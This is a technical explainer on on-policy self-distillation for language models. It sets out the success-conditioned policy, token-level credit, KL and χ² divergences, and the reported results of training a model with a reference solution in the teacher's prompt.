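# A Known Solution in the Prompt as a Stand-in for Conditioning on Success in Language-Model Training

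## Background: teachers, students and information available only in training

On-policy self-distillation trains a large language model using the model itself as the teacher. One copy attempts a problem unaided, while a second copy has a correct solution in its prompt. Training uses the second copy's predictions to correct the first copy's attempt piece by piece. The method was introduced for mathematical reasoning, where its failures are best documented. It spread quickly in 2026, especially to models that handle images as well as text and to agents that use tools.

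*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a school exercise: find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student, the model being trained, sees only the problem. Suppose it correctly finds f′(x) = 6x + 2, then fails to multiply the 6 by 2 and writes f′(2) = 6 + 2 = 8. The teacher has the same parameters, but its prompt also contains the reference solution (a known correct answer or worked solution supplied with a training problem), which here ends in 6(2) + 2 = 14. The prompt then asks for a new solution, but the teacher never writes one. Instead, the training program runs the teacher over the student's failed attempt and records its prediction for the next token at every point. After the 6, where the student wrote a plus sign, the teacher will probably predict an opening bracket because its prompt contains 6(2), and the update makes the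 student more likely to write a bracket there. Text that the teacher sees in training and the student never sees is called privileged context.

### Predictions and how to compare them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 150,000 entries in the open Qwen3 models that Zhao and colleagues used. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A model viewed as a rule for assigning next-token probabilities is called a policy. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy, and a prefix is the text of a rollout up to some token. The probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so a rollout of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

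A verifier is a program or check that marks a finished response correct (1) or incorrect (0). For mathematics, it usually compares final answers; for code, it runs tests. A teacher can provide feedback on unfinished responses, which the verifier does not score.

Suppose that after the prefix "f′(2) = 6", ignoring all other tokens, the student gives the bracket and the plus sign a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The token score is the log of the teacher's probability for a token minus the log of the student's. The plus sign, which the student wrote, scores log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6 in natural logarithms. The bracket scores about +0.6.

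KL divergence turns such comparisons into one number for the whole distribution. From teacher T to student S, it is

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) · log(T(v) / S(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two distributions agree. In the example it comes to 0.37. This direction, from teacher to student, is the forward KL. The reverse KL swaps the two roles and comes to 0.51; it equals the average token score over the student's own choices, with the sign flipped, so a single sampled token already gives a rough estimate of it. The direction matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, fit a single bell curve to a teacher distribution with two peaks. Forward KL stretched the curve across both peaks, and reverse KL settled it near one of them.

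### Three sources of a training signal

The simplest use of a worked solution is to imitate it. Supervised fine-tuning raises the student's probability for each token of the solution. The signal is dense, since every token contributes, but it is off-policy, because the student did not write the prefixes. A student trained only on flawless solutions never practises continuing after a mistake of its own, such as "6 + 2". Song and Zheng recall a worst-case result from earlier imitation-learning theory, in which a small error rate on the expert's states can produce a total error that grows with the square of the number of steps, and reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens.

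Zhao and colleagues saw imitation fail in practice, though perhaps for a different reason. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on worked solutions, and the average score on three sets of competition problems fell at every size, including from 61.8% to 59.8% for the largest model. The scores are Avg@12, the share of correct responses among 12 samples per problem, averaged over problems. The models ran in thinking mode, writing a long reasoning trace before each answer. They blame the drop on the terse style of the solutions, which shortened the models' reasoning at test time, so it is not clear evidence against off-policy training itself.

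Reinforcement learning with a verifier avoids the mismatch because the student trains on its own rollouts, which makes the training on-policy. The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the student samples a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and every token of rollout i receives the same credit, known as its advantage:

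Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

The update then makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely, within limits on how much one step can change the model. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a correct rollout gets a credit of +1.73 and each token in an incorrect one gets −0.58. In the failed attempt at the derivative, the correct line f′(x) = 6x + 2 gets the same penalty as the mistake that follows it.

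The formula also produces no update for a problem when all rollouts share one outcome, because every reward then equals the mean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance of such a group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's success rate on the problem and G is the group size. At a success rate of 5% and a group size of eight, about two groups in three produce no update. They applied this expression to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the solve rates of one 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 44% of problems would yield no signal at a group size of eight and 17% at a group size of 64. Those figures are for a frozen model, but the loss of signal also occurs during training. In Zhao and colleagues' GRPO run on the smallest Qwen3 model, more than half of the batches had no variation in reward within 100 steps. Variants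 of GRPO reduce this loss. DAPO, for example, discards groups that share one outcome and samples replacements, which requires more sampling. None of this helps with a problem the model never solves, which is where one would most like to use a known solution.

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own rollouts with a signal at every token. The student writes a rollout, a stronger model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens in a single pass, and the resulting scores determine the credit each token receives. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to having a coach grade each of your own chess moves. It compares learning from rewards to playing without a coach and getting only one result per game, and imitation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach.

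The article shows one such graded attempt, at a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The much larger teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which by then followed predictably from the preceding text. The 8 in the derivative example also follows from the text before it, since 6 + 2 = 8. But a teacher with 14 in its prompt may well give the 8 a low score, and it is not obvious that this would teach the student anything about where it went wrong.

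Dense scoring can take little computation once a strong teacher exists. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen developers, who started from a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning brought this model to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. Robert and Qader (2026) caution in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation, that AIME has only thirty questions, so one answer moves a single-run score by more than three points, and that two random seeds can differ by as many as fifteen points. They add that Qwen models sometimes improve even under a random training signal, while Llama and OLMo models do not. These problems could explain a gain of a few points much more easily than a tenfold saving in computation.

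Self-distillation uses the same model as student and teacher, but gives the teacher better information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give a small real example in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, where the privileged context is feedback rather than a solution. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a function returning all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that included n. They then added the comment "Don't include n" to the prompt and had the same model score its original answer. The few tokens responsible for the error received negative scores, while the rest scored near zero. Because this is a single chosen example, it shows only that such a result is possible.

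### Privileged information before 2025

The idea of a teacher who knows more than the student will ever see predates large language models. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed that training examples should come with a teacher's explanations, comments and comparisons. As Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) explain in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, ordinary supervised learning uses pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, while learning with privileged information uses triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is available only during training. If the task is to predict the result of an operation from what doctors know beforehand, x* might be the record of complications during past operations.

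They had a mathematical reason to expect a gain. Their learner was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes. When no boundary separates the training examples cleanly, the machine must estimate both the boundary and a slack value for each example, which measures how badly the boundary misplaces it. If a teacher could supply the slacks, the machine would only have to estimate the boundary, and the bound on excess error would shrink in proportion to 1/n, for n examples, instead of 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov put the difference at 320 examples instead of 100,000. No real teacher knows the slacks, so the method estimates them from x*. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012) summarises the 2009 experiments. In one, an expert wrote poetic descriptions of handwritten 5s and 8s. The experimenters turned these into 21 numbers for qualities such as tilt and "aggressiveness", and used them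 to train a classifier that would later see only the pixels.

Distillation had meanwhile developed separately, as a way of training a small network on the output probabilities of a large one. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) combined it with learning from privileged information in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*. Their procedure trains a teacher to predict labels from the privileged information x*, computes the teacher's softened probabilities, and then trains a student on x against a weighted mixture of those probabilities and the true labels. Including the true labels helps protect the student from a bad teacher. In the biopsy example, the teacher learns from an oncologist's report and the student learns from the image. The student never has to reconstruct the report, which would be harder than making the diagnosis. According to their analysis, the method helps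 only if the teacher learns well from few examples and the student learns faster from the teacher's probabilities than from the true labels alone.

Unlike a medical report, which is informative about the diagnosis but is not itself the label, a worked solution contains the answer. A language-model teacher with the solution in its prompt can get the final answer right by copying, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it gives good advice halfway through a student's attempt.

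Context distillation contributed the idea of a teacher and student that start as the same model. The name appears as a section heading in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Snell, Klein and Zhong developed it into a general method in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). They gave a model detailed instructions and examples, let it generate answers, and trained the same model to produce those answers without the instructions. On ten language tasks, the student's score, which measures word overlap with the correct output, rose from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4 with its full prompt. In a related experiment with written explanations, the student tended to gain most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher most (a correlation of 0.75).

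That result is encouraging, but it only partly applies here. Snell and colleagues trained the student off-policy, on text that the teacher had written. Also, an instruction applies to every input of a task, so a student can learn it once, whereas learning the reference solution to one problem doesn't help with the next unless the student also learns something more general.

Robert and Qader trace on-policy self-distillation back to this work on privileged information and count more than two hundred papers that build on the method. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) draws the same connection and examines what the reference contributes beyond the distillation. Answering that requires a standard for judging the teacher. If computation were unlimited, a natural candidate for the ideal teacher would be the student itself, as it behaves when its attempt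 turns out to be correct. A model that has only read the solution can then be judged by how well it imitates that teacher.

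## The policy conditioned on success

Let a model attempt one problem many times, and discard every attempt that the verifier marks incorrect. The remaining attempts follow a distribution of their own. It consists entirely of text the model could already write, and all of it is correct. This distribution is the success-conditioned policy, π+. If π(o|q) is the probability that the model answers problem q with response o, and R(o) is the verifier's mark of 1 or 0, then

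π+(o|q) = π(o|q) · R(o) / Z,

where Z is the model's success rate on the problem. The factor R(o) removes incorrect responses, and dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. Correct responses keep their proportions, so a solution that the model writes ten times as often as another remains ten times as likely.

### From whole responses to single tokens

A teacher for on-policy training must supply a probability for every possible next token after any prefix. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, derive this form of π+ and treat it as the ideal teacher. The derivation takes one application of Bayes' rule. Let h be the problem together with the response so far, and let hy be the same text with the token y added. V(h) is the success value, the probability that the model ends with a correct response if it continues from h. The probability that the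 model writes y next and then succeeds is π(y|h) · V(hy). Dividing by V(h), the probability that it succeeds at all from h, gives the share of successful continuations that begin with y:

π+(y|h) = π(y|h) · V(hy) / V(h).

Suppose a solution can open with one of three steps, A, B or C, each a single token. The model chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and then succeeds with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. Of 100 attempts, 60 begin with A and 12 of those succeed, 30 begin with B and 15 succeed, and 10 begin with C and 9 succeed. That makes 36 successes, so V(h) = 0.36, and each opening's probability under π+ is its share of those 36.

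| First step | π | Success value after the step | π+ | Advantage | log(π+/π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.333 | −0.16 | −0.59 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.417 | +0.14 | +0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.250 | +0.54 | +0.92 |

C is by far the best opening, but π+ gives it the lowest probability because the model rarely samples it. If the model drew only its first step from π+ and then continued as usual, its success rate would rise from 0.36 to 0.333 × 0.2 + 0.417 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.50.

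### What the ideal token score measures

With π+ as the teacher, the token score is log V(hy) − log V(h) (last column of the table). In reinforcement learning, the advantage of a token is V(hy) − V(h), the amount by which the token changes the chance of success. GRPO's single credit per rollout is a crude estimate of this advantage. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the score and the advantage always have the same sign and rank tokens at any one prefix in the same order. *SHARPO* (2026), a method that assigns credit to segments of an agent's work, relies on this agreement. A useful segment in a failed rollout should get a positive adjustment, even though the rollout as a whole counts against it.

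Differences in token score are not proportional to differences in success. Moving a little probability from A to B raises success by 0.3 per unit moved, and moving it from B to C raises success by 0.4. The corresponding differences in token score are 0.92 and 0.59, so the scores make the less valuable move look better. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the general condition in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*. A score weighs all such small shifts correctly only if it equals a positive constant times the success value after the token, plus another constant, with both constants the same for every token at that prefix. A logarithm does not generally satisfy this condition. The distortion is worse between prefixes, where a token that raises success from 1% to 2% gets the same score, 0.69, as one that raises it from 45% to 90%.

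Advantages average to zero over the model's own choices, but the log scores average below zero (−0.16 in the example). Even a perfect teacher therefore gives the student's tokens a negative score on average, so a negative average does not by itself mean that the student is doing badly.

Each score is the difference between successive log success values, a form *GraphHCA* (2026) also uses to express credit for an agent's actions. Summing the scores over a whole rollout cancels the intermediate terms and leaves log R(o) − log Z. In the example, every correct rollout has a total score of −log 0.36, or 1.02, whatever its length. Every incorrect rollout has a total of minus infinity, because the success value drops to zero at some token, at the latest the one that ends the response. A real language model used as a teacher cannot produce such a score, since it gives every token a nonzero probability.

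### Comparing success with failure

The idea of judging actions by looking back from the outcome is older than its use in language models. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) asked how relevant an action was, given the reward that followed, instead of the usual question of how an action will affect the reward. They defined the distribution of actions among attempts that ended with a particular return and compared it with the policy's ordinary distribution.

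When the only returns are 1 and 0, there are two such distributions. One, q₁, describes the next token in attempts that will succeed, and is the same thing as π+. The other, q₀, describes the next token in attempts that will fail. Nguyen and colleagues credit this earlier work for the identity that links them:

log(q₁(y|h) / q₀(y|h)) = logit V(hy) − logit V(h),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of an event with probability p. In the example, the 64 failures include 48 that begin with A, 15 with B and one with C. The two-sided scores are therefore −0.81 for A, +0.58 for B and +2.77 for C. C now stands out much more, because failures hardly ever begin with it. *AgentOPSD* (2026) applies the same identity to whole turns of an agent, with the sign of the score as evidence for or against eventual success.

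Because log-odds accumulate, *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the log-odds of solving the problem, adds each token's two-sided score in turn, and converts the running total back into a probability. With exact scores, this yields V at every prefix. The changes in V are the advantages, which sum to R − Z over a rollout. In the example, that is 0.64 for a correct rollout and −0.36 for an incorrect one. For small changes, the advantage is roughly V(1 − V) times the two-sided score. This approximation gives 0.13 for B (true value 0.14) and, less accurately, 0.64 for C (true value 0.54). The factor V(1 − V) shrinks towards zero once the outcome is nearly settled, which corrects much of the distortion between prefixes.

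Harutyunyan and colleagues give an exact way to calculate an action's advantage without the policy conditioned on failure. An action gets a credit of 1 − π/π+ when the attempt succeeds and zero when it fails, and its advantage is the average credit over attempts that took it. For C, the advantage is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1/0.25) = 0.54. They tested their methods on small diagnostic problems, such as a chain of states with a shortcut to the goal, where a network can learn the hindsight distribution from experience. Text has far more possible states than these problems.

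### Following π+ to the end

The success rate of 0.50 came from changing only one step. A model that followed π+ at every token would always succeed. When we multiply the token probabilities of a whole response, the factors V(hy)/V(h) cancel from one token to the next and leave R(o)/Z. This recovers the original definition, which gives an incorrect response probability zero. The model would still open with A a third of the time, but would then choose only among the one in five continuations that lead to a correct answer.

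The argument assumes that correctness depends only on the text. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains why that matters. The tutorial covers a broader framework that treats a good outcome as already observed and infers the actions that led to it. Each step has a binary variable for whether it was optimal, which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. One computes the probability that every step from a given point on is optimal, working backwards from the last step. The inferred policy depends on the ratio of this probability after an action to the probability before it, just as π+ depends on V(hy)/V(h). If a correct final response has reward 0 and an incorrect one has reward minus infinity, exp(r) is the verifier's mark.

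Levine shows that this inference solves the control problem exactly when an action fully determines what happens next, as it does when a program appends a token to a text. In a random environment, conditioning on a good outcome also selects for good luck, and an agent that plans this way may take risks as though it had some control over chance. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) likewise notes that π+ imitates the actions of successful attempts but "cannot re-create the luck". This kind of luck plays no part in a mathematics problem with a fixed answer key, but it does affect an agent that calls tools with unpredictable results, so following π+ would not make that agent succeed every time.

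Many other policies also succeed every time, and what distinguishes π+ is that it is the nearest of them to the model. Take any policy T that writes only correct responses. On those responses π equals Z times π+, so

KL(T ‖ π) = KL(T ‖ π+) − log Z.

The first term on the right reaches its minimum, zero, when T is π+. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the same identity for safety training, where a filter accepts or rejects the model's responses. In the example, the distance from π+ to π is −ln 0.36, or 1.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that always opened with C and succeeded would be 2.41 nats from π. One that always produced the same 200-token solution, with each token having a probability of 0.8 under the model, would be about 45 nats from π.

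The divergence of 1.02 nats is for the whole response, and the first step accounts for 0.17 of it. If the response is a thousand tokens long, the 1.02 nats average about 0.001 per token. The ideal teacher for a problem that the student solves a third of the time therefore nearly matches the student at every token except perhaps a few decisive ones. In the opposite direction, from π to π+, the divergence is infinite if the model ever fails, because π+ gives zero probability to failed responses that the model can write.

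π+ can be softened for verifiers that return a probability instead of a pass or fail. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) weights each response by the verifier's score raised to a power α. An α of zero leaves the model unchanged, an α of one gives the distribution conditioned on correctness if the verifier's probabilities are accurate, and larger values favour highly rated responses even more. The method uses the verifier to steer the model during generation, without training.

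### A cautious kind of improvement

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct samples trains it toward π+. Practitioners did this long before anyone had worked out what it optimizes. Russo proves that π+ is the exact solution of a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods, which include the widely used algorithm PPO, search for the new policy with the largest estimated gain within a limited distance of the old one. The estimate is the average advantage of the new policy's choices at the states the old policy visits, so it becomes unreliable if the new policy moves far enough to visit different states.

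For π+, the measure of distance is the χ² divergence,

χ² = Σ (π+(y|h) − π(y|h))² / π(y|h),

where the sum runs over tokens, and states count in proportion to how often successful attempts pass through them. Nobody has to choose the limit. It equals a quantity that Russo calls action-influence, the variance of the success value across the model's own choices divided by the square of its mean.

The proof starts from the formula for π+, which implies that π+/π − 1 equals the advantage divided by V. For any candidate policy π′, the estimated gain is proportional to the average product of π′/π − 1 and this ratio. The constraint limits the mean square of π′/π − 1 to at most the mean square of the ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product is then greatest when the two quantities are equal, which happens when π′ = π+.

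At every state, the relative gain from changing the policy at that state alone equals both the χ² divergence and the action-influence. In the example, the relative gain is (0.50 − 0.36)/0.36 = 0.389. The χ² divergence is the sum of 0.119 for A, 0.045 for B and 0.225 for C, which is 0.389. The action-influence is the variance of the success values, 0.0504, divided by 0.36², which is also 0.389. Computing the χ² divergence requires only the two policies, so Russo suggests using it to predict the improvement from training before collecting and marking new rollouts.

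Always choosing C would raise success to 0.9, but its χ² divergence from the model would be 9, about 23 times that of π+. The token formula also limits how far π+ can move from the model. No success value exceeds 1, so π+ can multiply a token's probability by at most 1/V(h), which is 2.8 here. An excellent opening that the model tries once in ten thousand attempts would still be tried fewer than three times in ten thousand under π+.

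Exact conditioning on success never makes the policy worse. Russo proves that the relative increase in the probability of success from any state is at least the action-influence there. When the method fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged. In Russo's example, a policy chooses between two slot-machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If it pulls each arm half the time, it succeeds with probability 0.5. Of its successes, 49.5% come from the worse arm and 50.5% from the better one, so π+ pulls the arms in those proportions and succeeds with probability 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would succeed with probability 0.505, so conditioning on success closes 1% of the gap between the original policy and the best one.

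If two opening tokens had those success values, π+ would barely distinguish between them either. But in text, later tokens supply the rest of the improvement. Russo's exact formula for the total improvement sums V times the action-influence over all the states π+ visits. In the A, B, C example, the total must be 0.64, since the probability of success rises from 0.36 to 1. The first step contributes 0.36 × 0.389 = 0.14, and the remaining 0.50 comes from later tokens.

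Russo shows that the first gradient step of imitating successful attempts is the basic policy gradient on the verifier's reward, scaled by 1/Z. The two diverge later if training continues on the same samples while the policy changes. So a teacher that knew π+ would at first push the student in the same direction, on average, as reinforcement learning with a verifier, but with a much less noisy signal that gives credit for each token.

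These guarantees are for exact conditioning, and training only approximates it. For text, Russo shows that if the trained model's loss on successful responses exceeds the minimum by Δ nats per response, its success rate differs from that of π+ by at most √(Δ/2). This bound is fairly weak for long responses, since an excess of 0.1 nats over an entire response could already lower the success rate by as much as 22 percentage points.

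### Limits of the ideal

A training program may also condition on a proxy for true success. Russo shows that the gain at each state then depends on how strongly the proxy varies across actions and how well the advantages it implies correlate with the true ones. In a simulation with 100 slot-machine arms, 99 had volatile payoffs averaging 0.5, and one reliably paid about 0.9. Counting only payoffs above a fairly high threshold as successes improved the policy more than conditioning on a faithful measure of reward. When the threshold was too high, the method favoured the volatile arms and performance fell. The result is encouraging for substitutes in general, since an inexact criterion can sometimes work better than the exact one, but it gives no assurance when the correlation is negative.

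A verifier that compares final answers is already a proxy for sound reasoning. Whether π+ favors sensible next steps after a mistake depends on the student's ability to recover. In the earlier example, the student has written "f′(2) = 6 + 2 =" where the correct answer is 14. If it almost always writes 8 next and later notices the mistake 5% of the time, but once in ten thousand attempts writes 14 and passes, then the 8 gets a score of only −0.002 under π+, because writing it hardly changes the chance of success. The penalty falls on the earlier plus sign instead. But if the student never notices its mistakes, it can succeed only by writing 14, so π+ gives 14 a probability of one, even though 6 + 2 is not 14.

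If the student never solves the problem, Z is zero and π+ is undefined, since there are no successes to condition on. The same is true at any prefix from which the student cannot succeed. The ideal teacher therefore offers no help on the unsolved problems where GRPO also fails.

When Z is small but positive, generating rollouts until one passes the verifier yields a sample from π+. Li, Hong and Lan point out that every correct rollout in a GRPO group is already an exact sample from π+, and they use such rollouts as context for the teacher. Getting one correct rollout takes 1/Z attempts on average, or a thousand at a success rate of 0.1%. Each sample also shows only one choice at each of its own prefixes, and usually nothing about the prefixes of a failed attempt after the two diverge.

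Scoring a failed attempt requires V at its own prefixes, but the verifier marks only complete responses. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) names two ways to estimate the hindsight distribution: sampling many continuations for alternative next tokens from the same prefix, or training an additional model. For a 1,000-token rollout, sampling 100 continuations for each of ten candidate tokens at every position takes a million continuations. Near V = 0.36, each estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.05, probably larger than the effect of most tokens. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take 10,000 continuations per candidate. The estimates also go out of date because every training update changes π and therefore the success values.

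## Replacing the event of success with the text of a solution

Estimating the success values along a 1,000-token rollout could take a million continuations. On-policy self-distillation avoids this sampling by putting a correct solution in the teacher's prompt and running the teacher over the rollout once. This teacher and π+ come from two different operations, but it is easy to assume they are roughly the same because people describe both as the model "conditioned on" something.

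### Conditioning on an event and conditioning on text

π+ conditions on an event, meaning a set of outcomes, which here consists of the successful attempts. This adds no information from outside the model beyond the verifier's marks.

For a reference-conditioned teacher, the training program instead adds a text c to the prompt, and the network computes new next-token probabilities. No step removes incorrect responses. These probabilities depend on what the network has learned about how writing continues after a text like c, and much of the writing that follows a worked solution restates it.

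Two things would have to hold for the operations to agree. The first is that prompting works like Bayes' rule. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, call this posterior compatibility. It requires a single joint distribution over responses and supplied texts that yields both the student's predictions without the text and the teacher's predictions with it. For a problem q and a response o, we would then have

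π(o|q, c) = π(o|q) · P(c|q, o) / P(c|q),

where P(c|q, o) is the probability of the text given the response. Comparing this with the definition of π+ gives the second requirement: P(c|q, o) must be the same positive number for every correct response and zero for every incorrect one. A note that reads "this response passes" would meet it, if the model took the note literally. A worked solution generally won't, because it is more likely to accompany responses that resemble it.

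If posterior compatibility holds, the token score is log P(c|hy) − log P(c|h), where c is the supplied text, h is the text so far, and hy is h with token y added. This score measures how much y raises the probability of c. The ideal score, log V(hy) − log V(h), has the same form but measures how much y raises the probability of success. Shen, Huang and colleagues show that the two scores are equal when c only reports a pass or a fail.

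They present posterior compatibility as an interpretation, since training doesn't guarantee it, and they test one of its consequences on multiple-choice questions. They make four teachers, each with a different letter in its prompt as the correct answer. The student's probabilities for the four letters should then be a weighted average of the teachers'. On 100 questions about materials science, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model met this condition almost exactly every time, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did so on 80. This is weak evidence because a teacher with a letter in its prompt usually puts nearly all its probability on that letter, and a weighted average of four such teachers can match almost any student. The test also covers only the answer letter, not the reasoning before it.

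### The in-context assumption

The best-known argument for the substitution is in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), is for trainers who have expert demonstrations but no reward function. The teacher's prompt contains the question and a demonstration, followed by the instruction "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process".

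The argument starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. Let πₖ be the current policy and r(o, q) the reward for response o to problem q. The next policy should maximize

E[r(o, q)] − β · KL(π ‖ πₖ),

where β sets the price of moving away from πₖ. This problem has a known solution,

π\*(o|q) ∝ πₖ(o|q) · exp(r(o, q)/β).

When the reward is the verifier's mark, π\* multiplies the probability of each correct response, relative to each incorrect one, by exp(1/β). If the success rate starts at 0.36, a β of 1 raises it to 0.60 and a β of 0.2 raises it to 0.99. As β approaches zero, π\* approaches π+, so the success-conditioned policy is the limit of the optimum that Shenfeld and colleagues have in mind.

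Rearranging the solution expresses the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(o, q) = β · [log π\*(o|q) − log πₖ(o|q)] + constant.

Without a reward function, nobody knows π\*. The in-context assumption fills the gap with the model that has the demonstration in its prompt:

π\*(o|q) ≈ π(o|q, c).

Substituting this, and dropping β and the constant because they do not change which policy earns the most reward, gives the implied reward

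r(o, q, c) = log π(o|q, c) − log πₖ(o|q).

This is the sum of the token scores over the response. Shenfeld and colleagues show that a policy-gradient step on it equals, in expectation, a step that reduces the reverse KL from student to teacher. Self-distillation can therefore count as reinforcement learning with a reward inferred from the demonstration. (In practice they got the best results with forward KL.)

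The algebra holds for any text c. Even a prompt containing a wrong solution defines a teacher that is optimal for the reward it implies. The derivation therefore gives no reason to trust the reward unless the approximation is good.

According to Shenfeld and colleagues, that requires two conditions. Optimality requires the teacher's responses to earn about as much reward as those of π\*. Minimal deviation requires the teacher to be about as close to the current policy as π\* is, since π\* is the closest of the policies that do equally well. A teacher that recited the demonstration could meet the first condition but would be much too far from the current policy to meet the second.

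### The test on tool calls

They tested both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which a model must produce the right tool call from a description of the tool and a user's request. The model solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests that the teacher was doing more than copying the call. For the second condition, they measured a KL divergence of 0.68 nats from the teacher to the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

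A teacher with the answer in its prompt also does well in mathematics. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that on the 2025 AIME, a base model's majority answer was correct on 19 of 30 questions without the reference solution in its prompt and on all 30 with it.

The evidence for minimal deviation is harder to interpret. On each problem, a policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of at least −log Z from the model, where Z is the model's success rate. Averaged over problems with a mean success rate of 42%, that is at least 0.87 nats, more than the measured 0.68. The discrepancy probably arises because the accuracies come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, while KL divergence describes random samples. The model's samples may succeed more than 42% of the time, or the teacher's less than 100%. Either way, the comparison shows that the teacher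 is closer to the model than one alternative is, but not how close it is to the minimum.

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any success rate, the nearest policy to the model multiplies the probability of every correct response by one factor and that of every incorrect response by another. It also shows that a teacher with the same success rate is farther from the model, by an excess equal to the expected sum, over the tokens the teacher writes, of the KL divergence from its predictions to those of the nearest policy. This holds for any policy, so it does not prove that the excess is large for a teacher with a solution in its prompt. The excess would have to be measured, which Shenfeld and colleagues did not do.

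Their test also evaluated responses that the teacher wrote itself. In training, the teacher has to continue from the student's prefixes, some of which contain mistakes. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how often the teacher's most probable next token matched the reference in two settings. The rates were 78.0% and 80.4% when the prefix came from the reference, and 3.0% and 6.5% when an untrained student wrote it. This comparison exaggerates the problem because it checks the teacher's token against the one at the same position in the reference. If the student adds a single word at the start, every later position shifts, and a good next token would count as wrong. But the comparison does show that the teacher's accuracy on its own text is a poor guide to its usefulness on the student's.

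### What training with this teacher achieved

SDFT still performed well in training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three skills and compared SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. They also tracked the model's average score on six general benchmarks to measure forgetting.

| Skill | New skill: before | Fine-tuning | SDFT | General benchmarks: before | Fine-tuning | SDFT |
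|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned every skill better than models trained with fine-tuning, and forgot much less. A model trained with SDFT on the three skills in turn kept the earlier ones, whereas fine-tuning on each new skill eroded them. The tool-use student still scored nearly 30 points below its teacher's 100%, because it had no demonstration to consult at test time.

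In another experiment, the model had to learn facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. Before learning from the articles, it answered none of the questions correctly. SDFT brought the share of fully correct answers to 89%, compared with 80% for fine-tuning and 91% for a model that could look up the right article. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%.

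SDFT also helped a reasoning model when the medical data contained only short answers, without reasoning. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B-Think on these answers lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response length from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. With SDFT, accuracy rose to 43.7% and responses averaged 4,180 tokens. The teacher was given only a short answer but still reasoned in the model's usual style.

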